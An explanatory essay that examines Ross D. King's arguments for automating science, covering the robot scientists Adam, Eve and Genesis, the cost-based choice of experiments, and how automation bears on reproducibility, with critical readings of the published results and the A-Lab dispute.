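# Ross D. King's case for automating science

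## Why King wants science automated, and what a robot scientist does

Ross D. King is a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Since the late 1990s he has worked on machines that carry out scientific research themselves. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reported that one of these machines, a laboratory robot named Adam, had generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them by experiment. King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

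King uses the term "robot scientist" for a machine that forms hypotheses, chooses experiments to test them, physically runs those experiments, interprets the results and begins again. Engineers call this process a closed loop when the results of one experiment determine the next without a person choosing it.

King gave two motives for the work in his 2011 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robo Scientists*. One is to understand science better. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Anyone who builds a machine to do science has to make engineering decisions about matters that philosophers can leave open, such as where hypotheses come from or how an unseen gene relates to an instrument reading. The philosophical results have been modest so far. King, Schuler Costa and colleagues admitted in their 2018 essay *Automating Science*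 that robot scientists give no definite answers to the old disputes. For instance, their machines had to treat the world as real to work in it, but would have behaved the same if their builders had regarded theories as mere tools for prediction.

King's other motive is to make research cheaper and more productive, and this is the one he has pressed hardest since.

### The argument from productivity

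King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a long survey published in August of that year, opens with the argument in brief. He had supplied one of its missing steps that April in an interview, Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026). Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Science has raised living standards so far that billions of people now live better than kings once did.
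2. Grave problems remain, among them climate change, disease and hunger.
3. Countries could solve these problems with the technology they already have if they shared it, but they will not.
4. Science therefore has to become much more productive.
5. The only feasible way to achieve this is to apply artificial intelligence, joined to laboratory robots.

The third step makes the first obstacle political, as King openly acknowledges. He told Robohub that he sees no prospect of countries pooling their technology and resources, and no example of it in history. The historical claim is too strong. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that had rid the world of smallpox by 1980, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 richer countries have paid poorer ones to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those tasks were narrower and cheaper than replacing the world's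 energy supply, so King may still be right to expect no such cooperation on climate. But he only needs to claim that it is rare and difficult, not that it has never happened.

It is also unclear how far better science can overcome political obstacles. Better batteries and solar panels, two of King's examples, can spread because people want to buy them. Hunger is a harder case, since a country that will not share its grain may not share improved seed either. King accepts part of this. He said in the interview that if people still fare badly once the technology is good enough, the fault lies with human beings and no longer with constraints in the world. His survey adds that a few wealthy states and companies could end up controlling automated science, and that policy will determine whether they do.

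King mostly asserts the fifth step. The survey covers it in one sentence. In an undated opinion piece for the University of Cambridge, written soon after ChatGPT arrived, King used the same phrase, "only feasible way", and again did not compare automation with other ways. He had claimed less when his group announced Adam. R&D World quoted him then as calling automation "one way to make science more efficient".

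King comes closest to an argument when he discusses scale. He wrote in Scientific American that some problems need more research than the available human scientists can do. The survey's example is the living cell. Even a yeast cell contains thousands of interacting genes, proteins and small molecules, and no individual can keep every dependency in mind. That is a good reason to want machines for such problems, but it doesn't rule out other ways of raising the output of science in general. King told Robohub that the British research councils turned conservative after the financial crisis, that his group then went without funding for years, and that funders still avoid fundamental questions. If he is right, better funding rules would make science more productive even without robots.

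In the interview, King also claimed that humans are getting worse at science, citing a fall in the average economic benefit per scientist. He named no source. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, reports a similar decline. It found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But the paper measures the percentage growth that a given research effort yields, which can fall while the money value per researcher holds steady, because one per cent of a larger economy is worth more. It also attributes the decline to ideas becoming harder to find, and does not claim that scientists have become less able. King's argument holds without that claim, because if each advance takes more work than the last, cheaper research labour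 is worth having, whether it is human or robotic.

### Why science might suit a machine

King has long held that science is an easier field for artificial intelligence than most of ordinary life. His first reason is that scientific problems are bounded. Computer programs have traditionally been bad at identifying which facts are relevant to a problem, a difficulty King calls the "Cabbages and Kings" problem. A program that studies yeast metabolism can ignore unrelated subjects such as politics, much as a chess program can ignore everything outside the board.

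His second reason is that, although measurements may be noisy and theories incomplete, the physical world does not change its behaviour to mislead the person studying it. Programs used in business, politics or war face opponents who do. In 2011 King concluded that a robot capable of good science would probably be easier to build than one that could deal socially with people.

Both reasons hold best for a machine that works on one problem with its own instruments. Once a machine also learns from published papers, it depends on people again, and people sometimes deceive. The survey warns that someone could plant fabricated papers or manipulated data to skew a system's hypotheses. The boundaries also limit the machine, because someone has to draw them and a program cannot consider a cause that its designers left outside, which is how Adam made its one apparent mistake.

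### Adam's search for the genes behind an enzyme

Adam is an automated laboratory that would fill a small office cubicle. It has a freezer, three machines for handling liquids, three robotic arms, three incubators and a centrifuge, and it can start about 1,000 growth experiments a day. King's group built it to study how yeast turns nutrients into more yeast. Each step depends on an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction. Biologists knew which reactions some of these enzymes speed up, but not which genes carry the instructions for making them. King calls these orphan enzymes, and Adam's task was to find their genes.

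His standard example is 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an enzyme that fungi use to make lysine, a building block of proteins. Animals do not make lysine by this route, so a drug that blocked the enzyme might kill a fungus without harming the patient.

Adam began the search with existing knowledge, which the group had supplied as a model of yeast metabolism, written as logical statements, and a database of genes from many organisms. Adam's software looked in the database for any gene known to encode the enzyme and found one, called Aadat, in the brown rat. It compared the rat protein with the proteins that yeast can make and found three similar ones, encoded by the genes YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W (the 2011 article misprints the last as YJL202w). Similar sequences suggest descent from a common ancestor, and genes with a common ancestor often keep the same function. The software therefore proposed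 three hypotheses, each naming one of these genes as a source of the enzyme.

Logicians call this abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a fact that would explain it. In its first robot experiments, the group had used pure logic to do this. According to the *Supporting Online Material* to the 2009 paper, that method was too inefficient for a model of yeast's whole metabolism, so the programmers replaced it with the fixed series of database searches just described.

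The next step was to predict that if a gene encodes the enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond differently from normal yeast when given a substance close to the enzyme in the chain of reactions. Adam had three such substances in stock: lysine, 2-aminoadipate and saccharopine.

To test the prediction, the robot took yeast strains from a collection in its freezer, in which each strain lacks one gene. On a 96-well plate, it grew normal yeast and one altered strain, each with and without the added substance. Each of the four combinations filled 24 wells, arranged to even out differences between parts of the plate. Over several days, instruments recorded how much light passed through each well. Denser cultures let less light through, so the readings trace a growth curve.

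Interpreting the curves was one of the hardest parts because biologists had already found the genes whose loss plainly changes how yeast grows, which left Adam to look for small differences. Its software used decision trees, a form of machine learning that sorts cases through a series of simple tests, to judge whether each altered strain responded differently from normal yeast. It found a difference for all three genes.

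Adam measured only the light passing through yeast, not genes or enzymes directly, so King's group checked its result by hand. They produced and purified the protein from each of the three genes, as their laboratory notes on *Protein expression* describe. When they mixed each protein with 2-aminoadipate, the expected product, glutamate, appeared. They also bred strains that lacked two of the genes. Yeast lacking both YGL202W and YJL060W died, as expected if each gene can compensate for the loss of the other.

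The example is a little less striking than King's popular account suggests. According to the *Supporting Online Material*, the public database KEGG already listed YGL202W as a gene for this enzyme, so the enzyme was not strictly an orphan. The group concluded that, of the remaining two genes, YJL060W encodes the enzyme and YER152C "probably" does. Identifying two new genes for an enzyme that biochemists had studied since the 1950s is still a real result.

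The group demonstrated that Adam could repeatedly use its results to choose the next experiment, which its gene search alone does not show. They did this on a separate problem whose answers they already knew: identifying the genes yeast uses to make a family of amino acids. Adam did slightly better on this problem than their earlier, partly manual system. The next section explains how the software weighs the costs of different experiments.

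### Adam's results and its need for people

Adam's software proposed 20 gene-enzyme pairings, covering 13 enzymes. King wrote in Scientific American that Adam's own experiments confirmed all 20. His group then compared them with other evidence and found that 12 were new to science, seven were already known and one appeared to be wrong.

The technical accounts are more guarded. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 with high confidence and that the literature supports six more, where King counts seven. Two of the 20 results missed the usual five per cent threshold for statistical significance. The known pairings are still useful evidence because they show the method reaching correct answers that were missing from its database. The evidence for the 12 new ones is weaker. Only two, YJL060W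 and YER152C, were tested directly on purified protein. The other ten depend on differences in growth and on resemblance to genes in other species.

The apparent mistake concerned a gene called BCY1. Adam's software had paired it with glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The growth tests seemed to support this strongly, since all 11 substances that should have affected the altered strain did. But biologists already had good evidence that BCY1 helps regulate other enzymes, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of metabolism did not include this kind of regulation, so the software could not consider this explanation. The group left open the possibility that the gene does both jobs.

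King acknowledged that nobody could start Adam and come back several weeks later to read its conclusions. Its hardware and software often broke down and a technician had to step in, and its separate programs still needed some human involvement to work together. But he maintained that Adam formed and tested hypotheses without human thought or labour. In 2011 he said that, as far as he knew, no scientist outside his group had tried to reproduce Adam's results.

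### Can a machine that follows orders discover anything?

An old objection is that none of this counts as discovery. In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by her collaborator Charles Babbage, could originate nothing: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." On this view, the knowledge Adam produced was already implicit in what King's group had put in.

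King answers with an analogy from Alan Turing. Just as teachers do not take all the credit for their pupils' discoveries, programmers should not claim all the credit for their machines' ideas. The analogy addresses who deserves credit, which is only part of Lovelace's point. A pupil may come to ask questions that no teacher had in mind, whereas Adam's programmers chose the question and wrote the steps for generating candidate answers.

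King and colleagues conceded as much in 2018, writing that the objection "has real teeth" because neither Adam nor its successor Eve looks for its own scientific problems. They also gave a better reply than Turing's, which is that a robot scientist learns from the physical world, so its conclusions do not follow from its program alone. This seems right as far as it goes, since no one could have worked out from Adam's code how yeast without YER152C would grow. The facts were new, although people supplied the method and the question. King himself calls the resulting knowledge modest but not trivial.

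### Robot scientists and self-driving laboratories

In recent years King has written more often about "AI Scientists" than about robot scientists. The idea is the same, with more stress on general scientific reasoning. The name is easily confused with The AI Scientist, a 2024 program that does machine-learning research on a computer, without a laboratory, and writes up the results as papers.

King also distinguishes AI Scientists from self-driving laboratories. A self-driving laboratory chooses and runs its own experiments within a set domain, usually to find the highest yield from a reaction, the most active catalyst, or some other optimum. It can do this well without any hypothesis about why one recipe works better than another. An AI Scientist, as King defines it, has to propose explanations, predict what each would lead us to observe, and choose experiments that distinguish between them.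 Given the same robots and battery materials, a self-driving laboratory would look for the mixture that stores the most charge, while an AI Scientist would test competing explanations for what limits the charge.

King has not always drawn this line. In the Cambridge opinion piece, he used "Self-driving Labs" as another name for AI Scientists and put their number at around 100 worldwide. He told Robohub that most systems optimise something and do not do hypothesis-driven science, so the count would be much smaller under the 2026 definition.

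The distinction also applies to King's own machines. Eve, which he built after Adam for the early stages of drug discovery, optimises a process. His survey now describes Eve as the forerunner of self-driving laboratories and Adam as the forerunner of AI Scientists. His newest system, Genesis, works with yeast, as Adam did, but on a larger scale. It grows the yeast in continuous-flow bioreactors, which let the experimenter control how fast the cells multiply.

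## How automation is meant to make research cheaper and faster

King expects automation to save money and time in several ways. In an essay for the OECD, King, Peter and Courtney point out that robots can work day and night and that builders can copy a machine once it works. They add that software can compare vast numbers of hypotheses in parallel and pick the experiments that settle a question at the lowest cost.

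The simplest way to save money is to run the laboratory for longer hours. According to the essay, expensive laboratory space is used for about a quarter of the week, so a robot that never stopped could get up to four times as much use out of the same room. Robots can't make yeast grow faster, so in biology they mainly remove the waiting between steps. Copying helps most with software, which costs almost nothing to duplicate. A second set of robots costs about as much as the first, but a laboratory can add robots more easily than it can train people.

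Speed and copying alone cannot get through all the possible experiments in biology. In *The Robot Scientist Project* (2005), written before Adam was running, King, Young and colleagues calculated that testing every pair of 500 nutrients and other small molecules on each of yeast's 6,000 or so genes would take 1.5 billion experiments. At 1,000 a day, Adam would have needed more than 4,000 years. Software therefore has to do much of the work of choosing which experiments are worth running, and King has worked out the saving from this more fully than the other savings.

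### Choosing the next experiment

King gives the ideal rule in his 2026 survey:

V(H) = min over e of [ c(e) + sum over o of P(o | e, H) × V(H after o) ]

Here H is the set of hypotheses not yet ruled out, each with a probability, and V(H) is the lowest average cost of telling them apart. The letter e stands for an experiment the laboratory could run next, and c(e) is its cost. The letter o stands for a possible outcome, and P(o | e, H) is the probability of that outcome given the experiment and the current hypotheses. "H after o" is the revised set once the outcome is known. V is zero when there are no hypotheses left to tell apart.

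The best next experiment has the lowest total of its own cost and the average cost of all the work remaining after it. The later costs depend on the same rule, so the calculation starts at the end and works backwards.

In an invented example, exactly one of eight equally likely hypotheses is true. Testing a single hypothesis costs £10, while an experiment that shows which half of the set contains the true one costs £12. Testing the hypotheses one at a time takes between one and seven tests, since seven failures leave only one candidate. The average is 4.375 tests, or £43.75.

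Working backwards gives a better plan. With two hypotheses left, a £10 test of either one shows which is correct. With four left, halving the set and then testing one costs £22, against an average of £22.50 for testing one at a time. With all eight, halving twice and then testing one costs £12 + £12 + £10 = £34. This is 22 per cent cheaper than testing one at a time, even though it uses the more expensive experiment twice.

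It also takes exactly three rounds, while the other plan could take seven. A laboratory in a hurry could test seven hypotheses at once for £70 and finish in one round, so the best choice depends on how much the laboratory values time. King therefore wants to judge an experiment by its duration, the equipment it occupies, the scarcity of its materials and its chance of failure, as well as its price.

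The example is easy because its hypotheses are interchangeable, so only their number matters. In general, working backwards requires finding the best plan for every group of hypotheses that might remain. Eight hypotheses can form 255 such groups, and 100 can form more than 10^30. The task is equivalent to finding the cheapest decision tree, with experiments as the branching points and settled hypotheses as the leaves. This problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the problem grows.

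King's group therefore used an estimate. For each possible experiment, the software added the experiment's price to an estimated price for the work that would follow. It estimated that later work by multiplying the average price of the remaining experiments by roughly the number of yes-or-no results still needed. It then chose the experiment with the lowest total.

### The 2004 test against people and simpler rules

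The group tried this method on the robot that preceded Adam. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), King, Whelan and colleagues had the robot rediscover what certain yeast genes do in making a family of amino acids. They compared its choice of experiments with choosing at random, always choosing the cheapest experiment, and the choices of human scientists.

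In Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight yeast strains, each lacking one gene, and nine chemicals to feed them, singly or in pairs. That made 45 possible experiments per gene and 360 in all, which would have taken more than 180 days. The group allowed five rounds, or about ten days.

The software's choices cost a third as much as choosing the cheapest first and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The comparison with random choice overstates the method's advantage because one chemical had a relative cost of 9,375, while the next most expensive cost 633 and the cheapest 10. That chemical appears in nine of the 45 combinations, so a random choice would include it about one time in five, and any rule that favoured cheaper chemicals would avoid most of that expense. The threefold saving over cheapest-first is a better measure of what intelligent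 choice adds. Both figures count only the cost of chemicals, not the robot or its staff.

The 2004 paper describes the software as "competitive" with people. A year later, the group wrote that it had done as well as the best humans tested. Scientific American reported at the time that the humans were graduate students, that their results did not differ significantly from the robot's, and that the robot spent less because it ran fewer experiments. The test shows that software could choose experiments about as well as trained people on a small problem with known answers. Most of any saving over human scientists would have to come from their wages and hours, which the test did not measure.

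Later work suggests that choosing experiments well can also help on larger problems. King's survey cites a 2025 study in which Tosh and colleagues examined combinations of 206 drugs across 16 cell lines. Their software made useful predictions after about four per cent of the possible experiments.

### Eve and the search for malaria drugs

A standard drug screen tests every compound in a collection, which may hold millions, without using early results to choose what to test next. King's group designed Eve to be more selective. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015), Eve tests a random part of the collection, then retests the promising compounds at several doses. It uses the results to build a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. It then chooses the next 64 compounds,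 favouring those predicted to be active and those whose predictions are least certain. Eve uses the new results to improve the model and repeats the cycle.

Williams and colleagues used an economic model to conclude that selective screening is better than standard screening, and the OECD essay adds the qualification "under most circumstances". Eve saves time and material by skipping compounds, but any of them might have been a useful drug. The compounds it does select cost more to test, because the robot has to pick each one out and spread it over several wells instead of copying whole plates. Selective screening should therefore be better when compounds are scarce, tests are expensive and Eve's predictions are accurate, but worse when tests are cheap and missing a drug would be a great loss.

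The group also made the tests cheaper. They replaced an essential yeast gene with the matching parasite gene in one strain and the matching human gene in another. A compound that slows the first strain but not the second may harm the parasite without harming the patient. Each new test took one person about a month and cost about $15,000.

According to the OECD essay, Eve's most significant discovery concerns triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient of toothpaste. Scientists had known since 2001 that triclosan stops malaria parasites growing in the laboratory, but the enzyme they thought it blocked turned out not to matter while the parasite lives in the blood. In *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action*, Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018) report that Eve's screen pointed to a different enzyme, DHFR, which older malaria drugs also attack.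 The researchers then purified the enzyme and found that the version from one malaria parasite was more than 20 times as sensitive to triclosan as the human version.

This was useful science, but it is not evidence for selective screening, because Eve found the effect by testing a whole collection of about 1,600 approved drugs in the standard way. Triclosan was also only a candidate for development, according to Bilsland and colleagues, who noted that experiments in mice had given contradictory results and thought that chemists might have to modify it. A later study, *Contact-mediated triclosan delivery for transmission blocking of Plasmodium in Anopheles stephensi*, exposed mosquitoes to surfaces coated with triclosan. In these laboratory experiments, which used a parasite that infects rodents, the highest doses cut the number of parasites developing in the mosquitoes by more than 86 per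 cent.

### Genesis and the 2026 yeast study

King's plan for Genesis relies on scale. According to the OECD essay, it will have 10,000 miniature fermenters, compared with about ten in a traditional laboratory. Each would run a separately designed experiment every day, which only software could manage.

In the group's main experimental paper of 2026, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues grew their yeast in small plates instead of those fermenters, using the software that controls Eve's robots. They also drew on Genesis's database design and its standard vocabulary for recording results. Parts of the information system are therefore in use, but the thousandfold increase in experiments is still only planned.

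The study combined old and new forms of artificial intelligence. The researchers began with about 60,000 facts about yeast, written as logical statements. A program that learns logical rules found 735 patterns in them. A statistical model then linked these patterns to measured levels of amino acids in thousands of yeast strains and produced 1,933 hypotheses. In one pattern, cells with low resistance to lithium tend to contain little arginine, so extra arginine might protect them.

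The system used its language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only after this. One copy wrote an explanation of the hypothesis and drafted several plans for testing it. Another chose the best plan, and a third turned it into instructions that the laboratory's software could check and use. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary programmed rules could have done some of this work. They valued the language model mainly because it made the system quicker to develop.

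In each experiment, robots added a nutrient or similar compound to yeast under chemical stress and measured how well the yeast grew. They also measured the compounds inside the cells. The researchers report nine hypotheses:

| Compound added | Source of stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
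| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear effect |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear effect |

Three predictions about resistance were right, three were the opposite of what happened, and tests of three more showed no clear effect. When adding the compound did have a clear effect, the system predicted its direction about as well as chance, although six cases are too few to judge it by. The predictions also assumed that adding a compound would raise its level inside the cell. Only the caffeine result confirmed both this assumption and the predicted effect on resistance.

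Some of the failures were informative. Lysine strongly protected yeast against concentrated sugar, the opposite of what was predicted. The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the software's analysis of the earlier formic acid data, so the system did use the results of one experiment to choose what to test next. It chose aminoadipate because it was the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had in stock. The last hypothesis in the table needed no new experiment because the database already held suitable measurements.

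People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes moved plates between machines, carried files between unconnected computers, and checked each plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needed no human intellectual input once they had set its scope and limits. King said in a Chalmers news article, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), that such systems have "the potential" to save time and make better use of laboratories. His caution is appropriate because the study did not compare the system's speed or cost with those of a human team.

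### What a false lead costs

Engineers use "hallucination" for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A remark attributed to King, "hallucinations are hypotheses", suggests a more relaxed attitude to such statements. If a laboratory treats each of a model's claims as a guess to test, a false one should do little harm and an unlikely one may prove true.

How much automation lowers the cost of a discovery depends on how many of the guesses it tests are true. If each test costs £500 and one guess in five is true, a true finding costs £2,500 on average. If only one in 100 is true, it costs £50,000. Testing more false guesses also produces more false discoveries. If a laboratory tests 1,000 guesses, of which ten are true, and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than five per cent of the time, about 50 false guesses will pass along with the ten true ones.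 Until someone repeats the tests, five out of six apparent discoveries will be wrong.

Physical tests also take time. Each new hypothesis in the yeast study needed its own plate and 20 hours of growth. Testing all 1,933 one after another would have taken more than four years, so the researchers ranked them first. King's survey defines a hypothesis more strictly than the slogan does, as a testable statement that also explains observations, predicts something new or identifies an unknown regularity. By that standard, a hallucination is worth a laboratory's time only after cheaper checks have shown that it might be true.

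### Costs outside the experiment

The machines are expensive. In 2005 the group priced Adam's hardware at £450,000, and working out the specification had taken more than six months. Even a threefold saving on chemicals would take a long time to recoup that cost. According to King's survey, running an automated laboratory also takes experts in robotics, software and the science itself, and a small change of equipment can require substantial reprogramming.

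His main answer to the building cost is the cloud laboratory, a central automated facility that scientists pay to use remotely. Emerald Cloud Lab in California is one example, and Carnegie Mellon University has built a large academic one on the same system. Sharing the robots keeps them busy and spreads their cost over many users. But users have to ship their samples, can only use the procedures the facility offers, and risk becoming tied to one company's software.

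Cloud laboratories also employ technicians, whose work is easy to overlook. King describes robots that transfer liquids while a person loads the plates, opens packages, replaces pipette tips and deals with faults. He concedes that choosing experiments quickly brings little benefit if people still have to do a lot of work to prepare, repair and interpret them.

Other delays come after the discovery. Williams and colleagues estimate that developing a new drug takes more than ten years and costs more than $1 billion, and Eve covers only the early part. If that part took three years out of 12, for example, a machine that finished it overnight would still leave nine years of work, including clinical trials. Better early choices could save more than those three years by keeping bad drugs out of the trials, but Eve's published results do not show this.

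Faster research can also produce more papers without adding much knowledge. Cheaper research might just create more work for the people who judge the results.

In his survey, King warns that language models may increase the amount of plausible but poorly checked scientific text. He says that throughput doesn't show scientific value, because one deep explanation may be worth more than hundreds of narrow improvements. He wants evaluators to measure the time to a reproducible conclusion and the resources used over the whole cycle, and to compare both with what human scientists achieve. His group has not yet done this in its studies. It counted only chemicals in the 2004 test and made no comparison with people in the 2026 study.

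## How automation is meant to make results reproducible

Biomedical researchers often fail to reproduce one another's results. King blames much of this on the way scientists write down their methods. He believes that most published biomedical results hold up when the original laboratory repeats the work, and that if a second laboratory then gets a different result, the published method probably left out something that laboratory needed.

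King gives no figures for the first half of this diagnosis. A 2018 essay by King and colleagues even quotes a survey in which more than half of researchers had failed to reproduce their own experiments. The survey is weaker evidence against the diagnosis than it sounds, because it counts scientists who failed only once in their career, but it doesn't support the diagnosis either. King also lists other causes that better instructions would not fix, such as too few samples, mistakes in the analysis and claims that go beyond the data.

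He uses three terms for how well a result holds up:

- A result is repeatable if the same people get consistent measurements with the same method, equipment and materials over a short period.
- It is reproducible if it survives a relevant change, such as a new operator, laboratory or instrument, or freshly prepared materials.
- It is robust if the conclusion holds across a range of relevant conditions, biological systems or ways of analysing the data.

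For example, if a team finds that a drug slows the growth of one type of cancer cell, and finds it again the next day, the result is repeatable. If another laboratory finds the same effect in the same type of cell, the result is reproducible. If the drug also works in other types of cancer cell, the result is robust.

### What "overnight" leaves out

King's example of a poor method comes from a protocol for putting DNA into yeast. It tells the reader to add yeast to a few millilitres of growth medium and "incubate with shaking overnight at 30 °C". This leaves several questions open:

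- Should the yeast come from a single colony on a plate, a counted number of cells or an earlier liquid culture?
- How dense should the culture be at the start?
- Should the shaker run at 20 revolutions a minute or 400, and should it move in a circle or back and forth?
- Does "overnight" mean 12, 16 or 24 hours?
- What vessel should hold the culture, and how full should it be?

The answers affect the state of the yeast. If the cells double every two hours, there would be 64 times as many after 12 hours and, if their food lasted, 4,096 times as many after 24 hours. The food might well run out, so one scientist could start the next step with cells that are still dividing and another with cells that have stopped.

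Even careful scientists can leave practical details out of their reports. Drawing on anthropological studies, King and colleagues explain in a 2018 essay that scientists plan an experiment in broad terms, work out the practical details, and then report it in much the same terms as the plan. Each scientist decides which details to mention. A robot cannot start until someone has set a speed and a time, so those details are on record before the experiment begins.

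### From the protocol to the raw data

King's remedy is to make a method more like a computer program. It works in four steps:

1. Scientists or software write the protocol in a formal language, which gives each action a defined meaning and specifies its materials, quantities, timing and acceptable margins.
2. Software translates the protocol into machine commands, much as a compiler turns a program into instructions for a processor. It assigns each action to the available equipment and then generates the commands for those particular machines.
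3. The system records both what it ordered and what physically happened. A command to dispense 100 microlitres does not prove that the liquid arrived, since the robot may be blocked or badly calibrated. A balance, camera or flow sensor can confirm it.
4. The system links its records into a trail. A reader can follow this from the published claim back through the statistics and processed data to the raw measurements, the samples, the state of the instruments and the reason for running the experiment.

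King calls this trail provenance. It has to include the raw data because processing involves choices, and someone may later need to undo a mistake or apply a better method.

The first step requires an agreed vocabulary. King and the computer scientist Larisa Soldatova published one, EXPO, in 2006, and a second, EXACT, with other colleagues in 2008. Both are ontologies, which define the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. EXPO describes experiments in general, including their goals, structure and results, while EXACT describes the actions that make up a laboratory protocol.

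Even when a protocol defines an action, machines may carry it out differently. One may mix a sample by shaking it and another by stirring, and the two methods are not always equivalent. King therefore wants protocols to state when one method can replace another.

The 2009 paper on Adam describes a record of more than 10,000 research units, nested up to ten levels deep. These units link 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth to a logical description of the experiments that produced them.

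In their OECD essay, King and colleagues estimate that recording the data, conditions and procedures raises the cost of human-run experiments by up to 15 per cent, while a robot does it at no extra cost. They give no source for the 15 per cent, and robotic recording is free only after someone has paid for the sensors, software and vocabularies. Their stronger argument is that scientists still rarely document their procedures and errors in full, so robotic recording would be more useful for creating records that do not exist today than for saving money.

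A log contains only what its designers thought to measure. If a result depends on an impurity in one batch of growth medium, researchers can't detect the impurity from precise times and volumes, although a batch number might help them trace it.

### Eve and the breast-cancer literature

King's group has also used automation to check other people's results. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) used Eve, the robot built for drug screening, to test claims about breast cancer.

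The researchers used text-mining software to search 12,260 papers for statements that a drug changes a gene's expression, roughly how actively a cell uses the gene. It found 35,925 statements, far more than the group could test. The researchers kept those about genes that appear in two existing models of breast cancer and drugs that were easy to buy. They then selected cancer treatments and dietary supplements by hand, which left 74 statements.

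Two teams tested these in the same laboratory, months apart, using slightly different protocols. They used two breast-cancer cell lines, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231. Only MCF7 has oestrogen receptors, so the two lines can respond differently to the same drug. The robots exposed the cells to each drug at a single concentration for 24 hours, and the teams then measured the gene's expression. People did some of the work by hand, and Eve did not choose the experiments.

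To decide whether a drug had an effect, the researchers compared the number of replicates in which expression rose with the number in which it fell. If a drug did nothing, six replicates would all move in the same direction only about once in 32 attempts, which is rare enough to meet the usual five per cent threshold for statistical significance.

Roper and colleagues call 43 of the 74 statements repeatable, meaning that at least one team found a significant change in at least one cell line. In 22 cases, the change went in the direction the literature had claimed. They call the six cases in the same cell line as the original work reproducible, and the 16 in a different cell line robust. The 22 cases cover 21 statements because one statement is in both groups. That statement concerns SAHA, a cancer drug that lowered the expression of CCND1, a gene involved in cell division. It has the strongest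 support because both teams found the effect in both cell lines.

A change in either direction counted as repeatable, so the figure of 43 is easy to misread. In 13 of the 43, the change was the opposite of what human readers found in the source paper. Results with random directions would agree with the literature about half the time, so 21 matches and 13 contradictions support the literature only modestly. Each statement also had up to four chances to pass, with two teams and two cell lines, so a drug with no effect could have produced a significant result almost one time in five.

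The 31 statements that showed no significant change may still be true. Roper and colleagues note that cells of the same line can differ between laboratories, that their protocol may have differed from the original and that their results may be wrong. The dose also matters, since one source paper reported that a drug could raise or lower a gene's expression depending on its concentration.

The study does not test King's diagnosis. The researchers used their own standard protocols instead of the published methods and did not ask the original laboratories to repeat their work, so they could not show whether fuller instructions would have helped.

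The study also provides little evidence about whether other laboratories could reproduce a robot's findings. The two teams used the same robot in the same laboratory, yet both reported a significant change in the same cell line for only two of the 43 statements, and one of those changes contradicted the source paper. The teams may have run too few replicates to detect smaller effects.

### When the machine is wrong

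King accepts that automation does not guarantee reproducibility. If a robot always dispenses 90 microlitres instead of 100, its results may agree closely with one another and still be wrong. Repeating the measurement reduces random error but not systematic error like this. Several laboratories that use the same faulty software can also reproduce the same false result. King warns of an "industrialisation of error", in which one defective model, dataset or procedure spreads a hidden mistake through thousands of results.

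King proposes repeating important work in different places, with different equipment and software, and preferably with instruments that rely on different physical principles. This conflicts with the standardisation he wants elsewhere. As more laboratories share the same protocols, software and cloud facilities, results become easier to repeat, but each repetition provides weaker evidence for them.

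Adam's findings need this kind of independent support. King knew of no outside attempt to reproduce them when he wrote for Scientific American in 2011. He reports none in his 2026 survey either, although he lists easier reproduction among the arguments for AI Scientists.

Errors can also arise when software interprets an experiment, as in the dispute over A-Lab. This automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. To identify each product, software compared the powder's X-ray scattering pattern with the one expected from the predicted crystal.

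The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that the predictions did not account for disorder. The predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were therefore probably known disordered materials.

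Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better. He defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robotics, but not of the claim to have made new materials, which depended on the analysis.

The dispute supports King's case for provenance, because the critics needed the team's published data to check its conclusions. But even an exact record of how a robot made a powder does not establish what the powder is. King's survey cites A-Lab as a self-driving laboratory but does not mention the dispute.

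### Checking the literature continuously

King wants automated laboratories to test the scientific literature continuously. Software would extract claims and methods from papers, express them in a formal language and rank them by importance, uncertainty and ease of testing. Robots in different laboratories would then run the tests. The system would publish every outcome, including failures and inconclusive results, and update the probability that each claim is true.

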